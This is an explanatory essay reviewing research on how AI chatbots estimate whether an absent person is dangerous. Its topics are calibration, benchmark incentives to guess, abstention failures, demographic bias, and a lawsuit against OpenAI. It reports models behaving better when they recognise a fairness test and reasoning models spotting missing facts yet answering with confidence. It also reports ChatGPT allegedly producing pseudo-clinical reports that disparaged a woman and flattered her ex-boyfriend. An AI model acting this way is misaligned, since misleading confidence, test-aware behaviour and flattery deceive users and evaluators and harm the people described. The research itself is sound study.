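Two people who fit the same description can go on to do different things, so a good risk scorer often has to give middling probabilities. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used US census records to test whether 17 models did this. In the main task, a model read ten facts about a person, such as age and place of birth, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

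The researchers measured calibration by sorting the predictions into bands and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of people who earned that much. The average gap, in percentage points, is the calibration error.

Cruz and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a "base" model into an assistant. They first gave each model two answers, A and B, and measured the probability it assigned to each. The base models' scores clustered too close to 50%, while the tuned models too often scored people near 0% or 100%. On average, the base version of Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 points and the tuned version was overconfident by 22, although both ranked people equally well.

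The results changed when the researchers asked the models to state a probability between 0 and 1 instead, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Most of the tuned models became better calibrated. GPT-4o mini's error fell from 24 points to 5, though Llama 3 70B's fell only from 27 to 25 and Yi 34B's rose from 19 to 22. Instruction tuning therefore worsened the calibration of internal probabilities but generally improved that of stated ones, so "chatbots are overconfident" is too simple a summary even of this study. The results also suggest that if the mother insists on a verdict, she might do better to ask for a probability than for a yes or no.

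The study also tested how a model handles sparse information, which is relevant to accounts like hers. The researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only two facts about each person, then added more, two at a time. Both the base and tuned versions were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should have been. But the tuned version's scores were much more spread out at every stage, even with only two facts, which are little help in predicting anyone's income.

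Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models, all now old, on 316 prediction tasks from fields including medicine, finance and transport, using the models' internal probabilities. Calibration was again poor, with a median error of 24 points for GPT-4o mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. But on many tasks the scores were all too high or all too low, whereas overconfidence would make them too extreme in both directions. The models could often rank people by how likely they were to have the outcome without being able to estimate how common it was.

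That kind of mistake would matter a great deal in predicting violence. A model could rank teenage boys by risk fairly well and still estimate a risk of around 20% for all of them when the true rate is about 1%. An estimate for an outcome that rare can also be too high by much more than it can be too low. This is an extrapolation, though, because Ren and colleagues defined many of their outcomes in a way that made them fairly common.

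Models can do much better when they have the relevant rates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and gave them other agents' success rates on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. But nobody can give a chatbot the equivalent figures for sons whose mothers write such messages.

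A model's stated confidence can also stay high when its accuracy is low. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that models' average confidence stayed between 74% and 97% across tasks, while their error rate ranged from 3% for producing structured data to 80% for one set of factual questions. The models were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong. If the same is true of predicting violence, a chatbot's confidence would not help the mother decide whether to believe it. Ren and colleagues did find that more extreme scores tended to be more accurate, but mostly on tasks where the model already performed well.

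### Why training may reward a definite answer

Developers compare models using standard tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a school exam in which a guess might earn a point but a blank answer can't. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, checked ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

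A small example shows the effect. Suppose a test asks what the son meant by "you'll be sorry" and offers four readings: he will attack someone, he will leave home, he will hurt himself, or he was just angry. A model gives the likeliest reading a 40% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs a penalty and "I don't know" earns 0, then

average score for guessing = chance of being right − penalty × chance of being wrong

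| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" | Guessing pays only above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.40 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −5.00 | 0 | 90% |

With no penalty, the model should always guess, however unsure it is. The thresholds in the last column are calculated as penalty ÷ (1 + penalty). A model that followed these thresholds would not guess the son's words under any of the other three rules.

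The same researchers published a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced GPT-5's errors but also cut its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

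They then told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, exactly how they would score each answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative total scores, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. This is good evidence that models from late 2025 were overconfident about facts.

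Two other papers support the incentive explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting accuracy, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which human raters often preferred a confident answer to a hedged one, so training on their choices could teach models to sound sure. (Sycophancy is a separate problem, since a model can be overconfident when the user has no opinion.)

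These incentives may not push a chatbot towards answering "dangerous". If 1% of the boys become violent, "no, he won't hurt anyone" is right 99% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and a 9-point penalty for a wrong one, that answer earns 0.90 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. The penalty would have to exceed 99 points before "I don't know" scored higher. A test that penalized false alarms and false reassurances equally would therefore reward a model for reassuring nearly every mother, including the few whose sons will become violent.

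Kalai and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover the mother's problem. It covers errors that someone could detect from the question and answer alone, and they acknowledge that it leaves out questions that depend on facts the user hasn't mentioned. Whether "yes, he is dangerous" is an error depends on facts about her son that aren't in the text.

### What the mother left out

A trained assessor would want at least six things that her message doesn't contain:

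- Earlier violence. She mentions a door, but not whether he has ever hit, choked or injured a person.
- Access to weapons. He watches videos about them. She doesn't say whether there is a gun in the house or whether he has tried to get one.
- A target. She doesn't say whom he meant by "you'll be sorry", if anyone.
- A plan, such as a date, a place or some preparation.
- Changes over time. He might have withdrawn last week or three years ago, and this might be the first door or the tenth.
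- His own account of what he meant and what the argument was about.

The answers could greatly raise or lower the estimate. If he became quiet after a breakup, has never hurt anyone and has no way to get a gun, the message contains little to fear. If he bought a knife on Friday and has been naming a classmate, his mother needs help tonight. He may also have been violent before, even though she didn't mention it.

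Even with all six answers, nobody could be certain what he will do, because professionals with full files are often wrong. So a chatbot shouldn't treat missing information as the only source of its uncertainty.

### Whether models act on the gaps

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that have no supportable answer, along with others that do. One example is a question about how much medicine to give a dog, which includes the dose per kilogram but not her weight. Replying "I don't know", pointing out what is missing and asking for it all count as abstaining. The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025.

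Results ranged from nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions, to nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer. Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones. Models were usually right when they abstained, so their main fault was answering too often.

The mother's question resembles those in both sets. "Will he hurt someone?" is about the future, and models were good at recognizing questions with no known answer. "Is he dangerous?" sounds like a request for a diagnosis that a careful reader could work out from the details, and models did badly on questions of that kind. If that difference carries over, a small change in her wording could determine whether she gets a verdict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

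AbstentionBench may also give too much credit to answers like the one about "serious warning signs". It counts expressing uncertainty or adding caveats as abstention, so its grader, a language model, might classify such an answer as an abstention because it includes "I can't predict the future", despite what follows. The grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even though writing out their reasoning before answering gave them a chance to spot what was missing. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar drop in a newer group of models, which tended to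 identify the missing information early and then continue anyway.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* that the models they tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary fact. Rewarding two of the models for abstaining helped, but it did not close the gap between identifying missing information and abstaining. One of the two, a Qwen3 model, identified the missing information in 77.8% of cases and abstained in 63.6%, so it still answered in at least 18% of the cases where it had identified what was missing.

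One proposed remedy is to train the model to decide whether a question is answerable before it starts solving it, and to stop if it isn't. After this training, the models abstained nearly every time they identified missing information. The training also penalized them for abstaining on answerable questions, because otherwise they could have scored well by never answering.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones without telling the user. A simple instruction can get models to reveal some of this. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), two sentences telling the model to abstain if the information was insufficient markedly changed its behavior, though they gave no hint about any particular question. Kirichenko and colleagues had some success with a longer instruction, but doubted that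 it fixed the underlying weakness.

Models also seem to miss subtle gaps more than obvious ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models pictures and instructions for a robot. They declined 41.3% of the time when the object wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning made models in the GPT-5.4 family decline less often. Instructing a robot is very different from judging whether someone's son is dangerous, but a remark like "you'll be sorry" leaves a similarly subtle gap, because it has several possible meanings and a model can pick one without noting the others.

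Training may explain part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model, Tülu 3, through each stage of its later training. Training on example answers and preferences mostly made it better at abstaining, but it got worse on questions with missing context. The researchers suspect that the training examples contained few such questions. A final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers to problems such as mathematics, then reduced abstention. These results fit Kalai and colleagues' account, but a shortage of incomplete questions in training could also be part of the explanation.

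Zhang and Coston's *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (November 2026) describes a similar failure in a different setting. The researchers asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records, including the risk that a child would come to harm without intervention. As in studies of violence, the difficulty is that some children may have stayed safe only because social workers stepped in. A program that learns from the records as they stand will treat those children as low-risk.

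With no guidance, the newer models' programs accounted for the effect of past decisions on outcomes in only 23% of child-welfare cases and 2% of healthcare cases. In 57% of the child-welfare cases, the model mentioned the problem in its explanation but wrote a program that ignored it. When told how past decisions had affected the outcomes, the newer models nearly always handled the problem correctly.

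This evidence is about writing software, not judging a person, so it applies to the mother's question only by analogy. It is still a reason not to be reassured by a caveat, because a chatbot could tell her that it has heard only one side and then reach the same conclusion it would have reached anyway.

Most of these tests count a question to the user as a form of abstaining and don't check whether the question was useful. K-Bench is better evidence on that, because it scored how thoroughly models explored risk with simulated patients. Refusing is right when a mathematics problem has a missing number, because the problem has no answer, but the mother needs some reply, even if it is only advice and a few questions.

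### Whether more background helps

If missing information is the problem, adding it should improve a model's judgment. Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Words Like Knives*, using conflicts between relatives, partners and friends. They had GPT-4 write 5,772 conversations, each with two alternative backstories, one that made a chosen character look better and one that made the same character look worse. For example, a mother who tells her daughter "You should spend more time at home with me" could be grieving or controlling.

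For 120 of the conversations, people read one of the backstories and rated how hurtful each line was. Those who read the unflattering version felt much less sympathy for the character and found the character's way of talking more problematic.

Three models then rated the same lines with different amounts of information. The table shows how closely their ratings matched those of people who had read that backstory, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

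| Model and backstory | Line alone | With the conversation | With the backstory too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, flattering | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, unflattering | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, flattering | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, unflattering | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, flattering | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unflattering | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

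The conversation helped in every case, but flattering backstories brought no significant improvement. Unflattering backstories helped only GPT-4o, and made Llama and Gemini perform worse than they did with the line alone.

In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama and Gemini rated lines with unflattering backstories as more hurtful than people did, by 0.25 and 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Both models seem to have taken a bad impression of the character and applied it to too many lines. Shen and colleagues suggest instead that the models may have read the backstory as an excuse for the character and so underrated the harm, but that would have made their ratings lower than people's.

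The models also predicted whether each line would make the listener feel better, worse or the same. On this task, the unflattering backstory improved GPT-4o's and Llama's predictions but made Gemini's much worse, so the effect varies with the model as well as the task.

In this study, "violent communication" means blaming, demanding or judging, not physical violence. The conversations are invented, and their raters agreed only moderately with one another, so no model could have scored close to 100. The models are also old by now.

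Still, the kind of background the mother adds matters. If a chatbot asks her to "tell me more about him", she may describe what he is like, which is roughly what the backstories did, and a frightened description might lead the chatbot to overestimate the risk. "Has he ever injured anyone?" is a question about a specific event. The experiment doesn't test that kind of question, but its results give no reason to think that facts about earlier violence or access to a gun would mislead a model in the same way.

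### Whether people would do any better

The question itself may cause the overconfidence, since any reader who had to give a verdict from six sentences might claim more than the evidence supports. Research on people gives this idea some support. In an experiment by Brenner and colleagues, students who read one side of a lawsuit were more confident than those who read both. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, concludes that judges give too much weight to striking information, and a punched door and a shout of "you'll be sorry" would stand out to any reader.

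Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct comparison in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 defendants in Florida, covering age, sex, the charge and any criminal record. The models had to predict, yes or no, whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Members of the public had already answered the same question from the same descriptions, and the researchers also had scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts.

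Police arrested 47.6% of the defendants again within two years. The public and COMPAS both predicted reoffending at close to that rate, while all three models predicted it too often. The models were no more accurate than the public, though the best of them came close to COMPAS's accuracy. The people and the models had the same few facts and the same forced choice, but only the models overpredicted. This is evidence that the question alone did not cause the overprediction. The result is also consistent with Farber's finding that chatbots gave invented offenders higher risk scores than criminologists did.

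But the people had two advantages. The human answer for each defendant was the majority vote of 20 people, which hides how far any one of them went wrong. *Man and machine* also points out that participants in this kind of research learned immediately whether each prediction was right, which is unrealistic. After a few dozen defendants, anyone could notice that about half reoffend and adjust their predictions. The models got no such feedback. They may have gone wrong because they didn't know how common the outcome was, a mistake Ren and colleagues describe, and people without feedback might have made it too.

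The setup also discouraged the models from declining. Mallari and colleagues started each answer for them with a phrase like "if I had to choose". In a version with photographs, GPT-4o refused to answer most of the time until the researchers told it that it was a judge. A friend who heard the mother's story might also say "I don't know, what's he been like lately?" before judging.

None of this research compares one chatbot with one ordinary person when both are hearing an account of someone's relative for the first time and both are free to say they can't tell. A friend of the user would have no better idea than the chatbot of how many boys like the one described become violent, but the friend may have met him.

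## How gender, language and background change the label

A chatbot might answer the mother differently if she wrote about a daughter, wrote in Chinese, or added that her son has schizophrenia. Researchers look for such effects with paired tests, in which they change only one detail about the people in a story and compare the model's answers. These tests give good evidence that gender affects how harshly chatbots talk about people, and that language affects the help they offer. There is much less evidence about predictions of violence, and some of it contradicts common stereotypes.

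### What a paired test proves

If only one detail of a story changes, such as "son" to "daughter", and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, then that detail caused the difference. Comparing answers about real sons and daughters couldn't show this, because their stories would differ in many other ways. But the result of changing one detail applies only to the models, stories and wording tested, and it doesn't show which answer is better.

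Researchers can easily mistake noise for bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The paper recommends using several names per group and reporting how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

Obvious tests can also hide bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a reliable effect of race or gender. When the models had to rank four identical cases with different names, they declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so the ties are weak evidence of how it would treat real users.

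A difference between two answers also isn't always bias. Men commit most serious violence, so a well-calibrated model might give a son a higher risk than a daughter. But the relevant comparison is between boys and girls whose mothers would write the same message, and the gap between their risks could be much smaller. In an invented example, boys are five times as likely as girls to become violent, and 60% of violent teenagers of either sex have mothers who would write the message. Among harmless teenagers, 30% of boys but only 6% of girls have mothers who would write it, because fewer harmless girls punch doors.

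| Per 10,000 teenagers of each sex (invented) | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Become violent | 100 | 20 |
| Violent, and the mother writes the message | 60 | 12 |
| Harmless, and the mother writes the message | 2,970 | 599 |
| Share violent among those with the message | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With these numbers, the son and the daughter should get the same answer. With different numbers, the son's risk could be higher or lower than the daughter's, and nobody knows the real numbers. A paired test can therefore show that a chatbot rates sons as more dangerous than daughters, but not whether it is wrong to do so.

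Judgments about the past are simpler. If a message says that someone hit their partner, neither person's gender changes whether that happened, though gender may affect how badly the victim was likely to be hurt.

### Harsher words for men

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 stories in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for advice. Each story has a version told by a man and one told by a woman. In one story, the narrator has spent the money a couple needed to feed their bees over the winter. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied to the stories. Gemini 3 Pro also scored all the replies, including its own, but the results were very similar when GPT-5.4 did the scoring.

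In conflicts between partners, the replies put all the blame on male narrators 23 percentage points more often than on female ones. They also used about three more punitive words for men and treated the men's behavior as more serious, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. They gave women more sympathy and offered more explanations for their behavior. The direction was the same for all ten models, but the blame gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the narrator's gender mostly agreed with the automated scores.

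The gap in seriousness was largest, at about half a point, for stories of mild violence. Some of that could be reasonable, since a shove from a man may on average do more harm than a shove from a woman. But physical danger can't explain why the models blamed men more for controlling a partner's money or invading her privacy. The partner stories switched the partner's gender along with the narrator's, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

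The stories about public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, are a cleaner test because only the narrator's gender changed. In those stories, the blame gap shrank to 6 points and the gap in seriousness almost disappeared. The results are therefore strong evidence that models respond more harshly to men, but weaker evidence that they judge men to be more dangerous. Si and colleagues tested only narrators describing their own behavior, and a mother describing her son might get a different reaction.

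### Who counts as a victim of partner violence

*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation closer to that of the absent person. The study used 475 posts from the relationship forum that van Nuenen used, each rewritten to cover all four combinations of male and female writer and partner. Four models classified whether each version described partner violence, which could include psychological or financial abuse. The table shows how often they classified a post as partner violence. The paper refers to the OpenAI model as both GPT-5o and GPT-4o.

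| Writer and partner | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | OpenAI model | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman writing about a man | 19.7% | 32.3% | 16.2% | 31.1% |
| Man writing about a woman | 16.4% | 31.5% | 12.2% | 30.6% |
| Woman writing about a woman | 16.1% | 35.5% | 14.8% | 40.1% |
| Man writing about a man | 19.9% | 35.5% | 17.1% | 36.3% |

Prama and colleagues conclude that men abused by women may need stronger evidence before a model recognizes the abuse. The first two rows support this for Grok and the OpenAI model, where the gaps are 3 to 4 points, but the gaps for Gemini and Llama are less than a point.

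In the statistical analysis, all four models had lower odds of answering "yes" when a man wrote about a female partner than when he wrote about a male one. When the writer was a woman, Gemini and Llama answered "yes" more often if her partner was also a woman. Llama mainly tended to answer "yes" more often for same-sex couples, which the usual stereotype about male abusers doesn't explain.

Nobody had established which posts described abuse, so either the higher or the lower rates could be more accurate. The models could answer "unclear", which the researchers counted as "no". Gemini's results for the two kinds of same-sex couple are identical on all ten questions, which looks like an error in the data. The choice of chatbot mattered more than gender. When a woman wrote about a man, Gemini and Llama answered "yes" about twice as often as the OpenAI model.

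### The same request in nine languages

*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested how seven models respond to a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She asks the chatbot to help her write a letter apologizing for having refused, taking all the blame and agreeing to the tracking. The models received this request in nine languages, with small variations, and gave 3,528 replies.

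GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter in any language. The other five models declined to write it in 76% of their Hebrew replies, 70% of their English ones, 36% of their Hindi ones and 20% of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined in 84% of its English replies and 2% of its Chinese ones. A shortage of training text doesn't explain this order, because there is far more training text in Chinese than in Hebrew.

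Language had less effect on what the replies said about the situation. Chang and colleagues gave each reply up to three points for calling the boyfriend's behavior controlling, telling the woman she wasn't at fault, and treating the decision as hers. The five models averaged 1.96 in English and 1.76 in Chinese, but the difference was not statistically significant. They scored higher in Catalan, French, Spanish and Russian than in English. Two-thirds of the letters came with a reply that called the boyfriend's behavior controlling. A chatbot can therefore describe an absent person similarly in two languages but give the asker very different help.

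Base rates can't justify this gap, since the request and the pressure behind it were the same in every language. The boyfriend's excuse also changed the answers. The five models declined 67% of the time when the woman said he only wanted to keep her safe, compared with 45% both when she mentioned only his love and when she said an earlier girlfriend had cheated on him.

All of this comes from one scenario, and none of the models had to say how dangerous the boyfriend was.

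### Age, ethnicity and dialect

Myers and Gao (2025), in *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, used a questionnaire that psychologists had validated on people. It describes ten everyday conflicts and asks how the respondent would react. They told models to answer as a person of a given race and age from a given American county. When the models had to choose from ten reactions, they always picked the most passive ones, whatever identity they were given.

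Myers and Gao then measured the probability each model assigned to a set of prewritten passive, non-violent and violent reactions. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ranked the violent reactions highest in 77% of cases, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models mostly assigned violence a lower probability when playing a 15-year-old than when playing a 25- or 35-year-old, the opposite of what criminology would suggest. Myers and Gao suspect that the models responded cautiously in case a real teenager was asking.

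They describe these results as hidden violent tendencies, which seems too strong, because the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its wording is. More importantly, the questionnaire measures which reaction a model selects while playing a role, which is a different task from predicting what someone else will do, so a model could select peaceful reactions when playing a 15-year-old and still label a real 15-year-old dangerous.

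Dialect has clearer effects. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 models rated speakers of African American English as more toxic. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) compared matched texts in different dialects and found that models linked African American English with words such as "aggressive", and Nigerian Pidgin with "dangerous". Tests that state someone's race can miss these effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models described African Americans favorably when a prompt mentioned race, but judged them negatively when only dialect suggested their race.

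These studies test judgments of the speaker. The mother wrote the message, and her son speaks only three words in it. If she wrote in African American English, a chatbot might judge her less favorably, or her son, or neither. No published study seems to have varied ethnicity or dialect in a relative's request to judge whether someone is dangerous.

### When models recommend calling the police

The best-known study of whether models recommend calling the police is *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* by Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024). They showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 real doorbell videos and asked whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. The models rarely said there was a crime, but when human viewers had seen no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police 12% of the time (excluding its many refusals),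 Gemini 39% and Claude 43%.

After accounting for what happened in each video, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods with more white residents. They were not more likely to recommend it when the people in the video had darker skin. But the test didn't compare matched pairs of videos. Real videos from different neighborhoods differ in many ways, and the factors that Jain and colleagues measured explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' answers.

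In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on paired versions of invented emergency calls. The models read the calls in English and Chinese and gave each a priority from 1 to 5. The two versions of a call differed in someone's gender, or one version added a sign that the person was Muslim or a statement that he was Black.

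These details barely changed the label when the call described violence in progress, such as a stabbing. The label shifted by an average of 0.015 levels in either direction, compared with 0.207 in ambiguous calls. The mother's message is also ambiguous, so a detail about the person may have the most influence in cases like hers.

The effect of describing a man's background was hard to predict. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of an English call about an abandoned bag by 0.39 levels on average. Similar signs lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument, mainly because Claude and DeepSeek lowered it sharply. When a caller reported that a man had followed them home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.22 levels in English. The comparison call didn't mention race, so part of this effect could come from adding any description. A version describing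 the man as white would have been a better control.

### Mental illness

The most relevant test for the mother's question is in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025). They gave GPT-4o and four Llama models short descriptions of people with signs of depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or just everyday worries, and asked, among other things, how likely each person was to be violent toward others. Llama 3.1 405B almost always answered that violence was likely for the person with signs of schizophrenia. That person hears voices, has withdrawn from family life and paces at night, but hasn't hurt or threatened anyone.

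Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, repeated the test with eight mostly newer models and read their written reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning contained more stigma than the answers, and assumptions of danger appeared mainly in the cases of schizophrenia and alcohol dependence. One model called working closely with a man who had symptoms of schizophrenia "unsafe". Neither study found a significant difference by race or gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did comparatively well in parts of this test, but it also scored the reasoning, including its own.

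These studies don't isolate the effect of a diagnosis, because the descriptions never name one and the schizophrenia case differs from the everyday worries case in many details. Most of the ratings were also forced, though in the newer study the models could answer "do not know".

Sankar and colleagues argue that it can be inappropriate and stigmatizing to apply group statistics to an individual whose detailed description gives no sign of danger. This would go too far if it meant ignoring illness altogether, because assessors using the HCR-20 consider both major mental disorder and current symptoms. But those are only two of its twenty items, so a description of symptoms alone is a poor reason to call violence likely.

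### From a son to a daughter, and then a diagnosis

Suppose the mother's message stays the same except that the 17-year-old is a daughter. The evidence on blame suggests that a chatbot would describe her more gently and spend more of its reply on what she might be going through, but it doesn't clearly predict a lower risk label. In the study of partner violence, changing the partner from a man to a woman made two models less likely to identify abuse in a woman's account and two models more likely to. Those accounts were also about partners rather than children.

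If gentler wording did lead to a lower risk label, the son would face more false alarms, and the chatbot would be more likely to miss a dangerous daughter. The chatbot should give the same advice for tonight in both cases.

Suppose the mother adds, "She has schizophrenia." Going by the results for GPT-4o and Llama, a model that had to give a score would probably give a higher one. A newer model might answer more carefully but still treat the illness as a sign of danger in its reasoning. If the mother wrote "depression" instead, the studies suggest the label would change less. A good answer should still change, because "you'll be sorry" would then be more likely to hint at suicide.

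Nobody knows how much a diagnosis adds to a chatbot's risk rating when the message already describes a threat and a punched door, or whether the effect is the same for a daughter as for a son. Testing this would take at least six versions of the message (a son or a daughter, each with no diagnosis, depression or schizophrenia), each sent many times. The results would show whether the ratings differ, but not which are right.

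## When the judgment reaches families, schools and authorities

So far, only the mother has read the chatbot's answer. But people also forward, quote and act on such answers, and each new reader tends to see less of the conversation than the last.

Suppose she received the reply imagined earlier, in which the chatbot admitted it couldn't predict the future and then listed "serious warning signs". She sends her sister a screenshot of the list. The sister tells the boy's father, who lives elsewhere, that ChatGPT thinks his son is a threat. The father emails the school counselor to say that an AI assessment has found a fixation on weapons and an explicit threat.

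Nobody in this chain has lied, but the counselor doesn't know that the "fixation" was some videos or that the "threat" was three words shouted in an argument. The screenshot left out the admission about predicting the future. The phrase "AI assessment" also suggests that someone or something examined the boy, when the chatbot had only his mother's six sentences.

The counselor could also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier invented example, an account like the mother's had a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raised a 1% risk to about 2%. The chatbot's answer is based on the same account, so it should not raise the estimate further. If the mother also phones the school, and the counselor treats the chatbot as a second, equally reliable witness, the estimate rises to about 4%. If the counselor treats it as a neutral expert with a likelihood ratio of 12, the estimate rises to about 20%.

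A school with a threat assessment team would start by interviewing the son, and that might clear things up in an afternoon. A grandparent, an employer or a new girlfriend who receives the same email has no such procedure.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman, using the name Jane Doe, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is about an ex-boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had used the GPT-4o model heavily for months. She alleges that after she ended the relationship, he asked ChatGPT to analyze the breakup and it produced dozens of reports on her in the style of a clinical assessment.

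One report allegedly gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Another rated her on twelve dimensions, including truthfulness and "Ethical Boundary Integrity". Doe told OpenAI that he had sent a report scoring her 31.2 out of 120 (also 26%) to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his entire family.

The format made the reports look independent. According to the complaint, they referred to an analytical framework at a "$3,000/hr" level and to a nonexistent citation style that sounded like one from the American Psychological Association. A score of 31.2 also looks like a measurement, but Doe says the man supplied all the input, so her colleagues could learn nothing about her from the score's precision.

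Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) says the reports portrayed her as "psychologically defective, abusive, and dangerous". The passages quoted in the complaint contain accusations of lying, manipulation and "covert psychological abuse", but no estimate of how likely she is to be violent. They are closer to the long Claude conversations in which users' partners came to be described as "abusive" or "narcissistic" than to a judgment of violence risk. Her managers may not have distinguished between accusations of abuse and a judgment that she was likely to be violent.

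In one of his emails, the man wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but that after thousands of hours of input it scored him as "a level 10 in sanity". If that is accurate, the chatbot's earlier replies contradicted his own view of his health, and he later quoted the opinion he preferred. Someone can also keep asking a chatbot about another person until the answer suits him, then forward only that answer. The recipients can't see that he chose both what to tell the chatbot and which reply to keep.

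If Doe's account is right, the chatbot made both kinds of error in the same dispute by describing her as an abuser and reassuring a man who was becoming dangerous. She says he left her threatening voicemails in December 2025. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, covering bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, so no jury has decided whether he is guilty.

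Doe also blames OpenAI's staff. She alleges that an automated system shut down his account in August 2025 for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more.

OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing her complaint, had suspended the relevant accounts, and had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI also said that it suspended the man's account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. This seems to conflict with the November reply that Doe quotes, unless by "the situation" OpenAI meant his release from custody, which a court ordered the same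 day.

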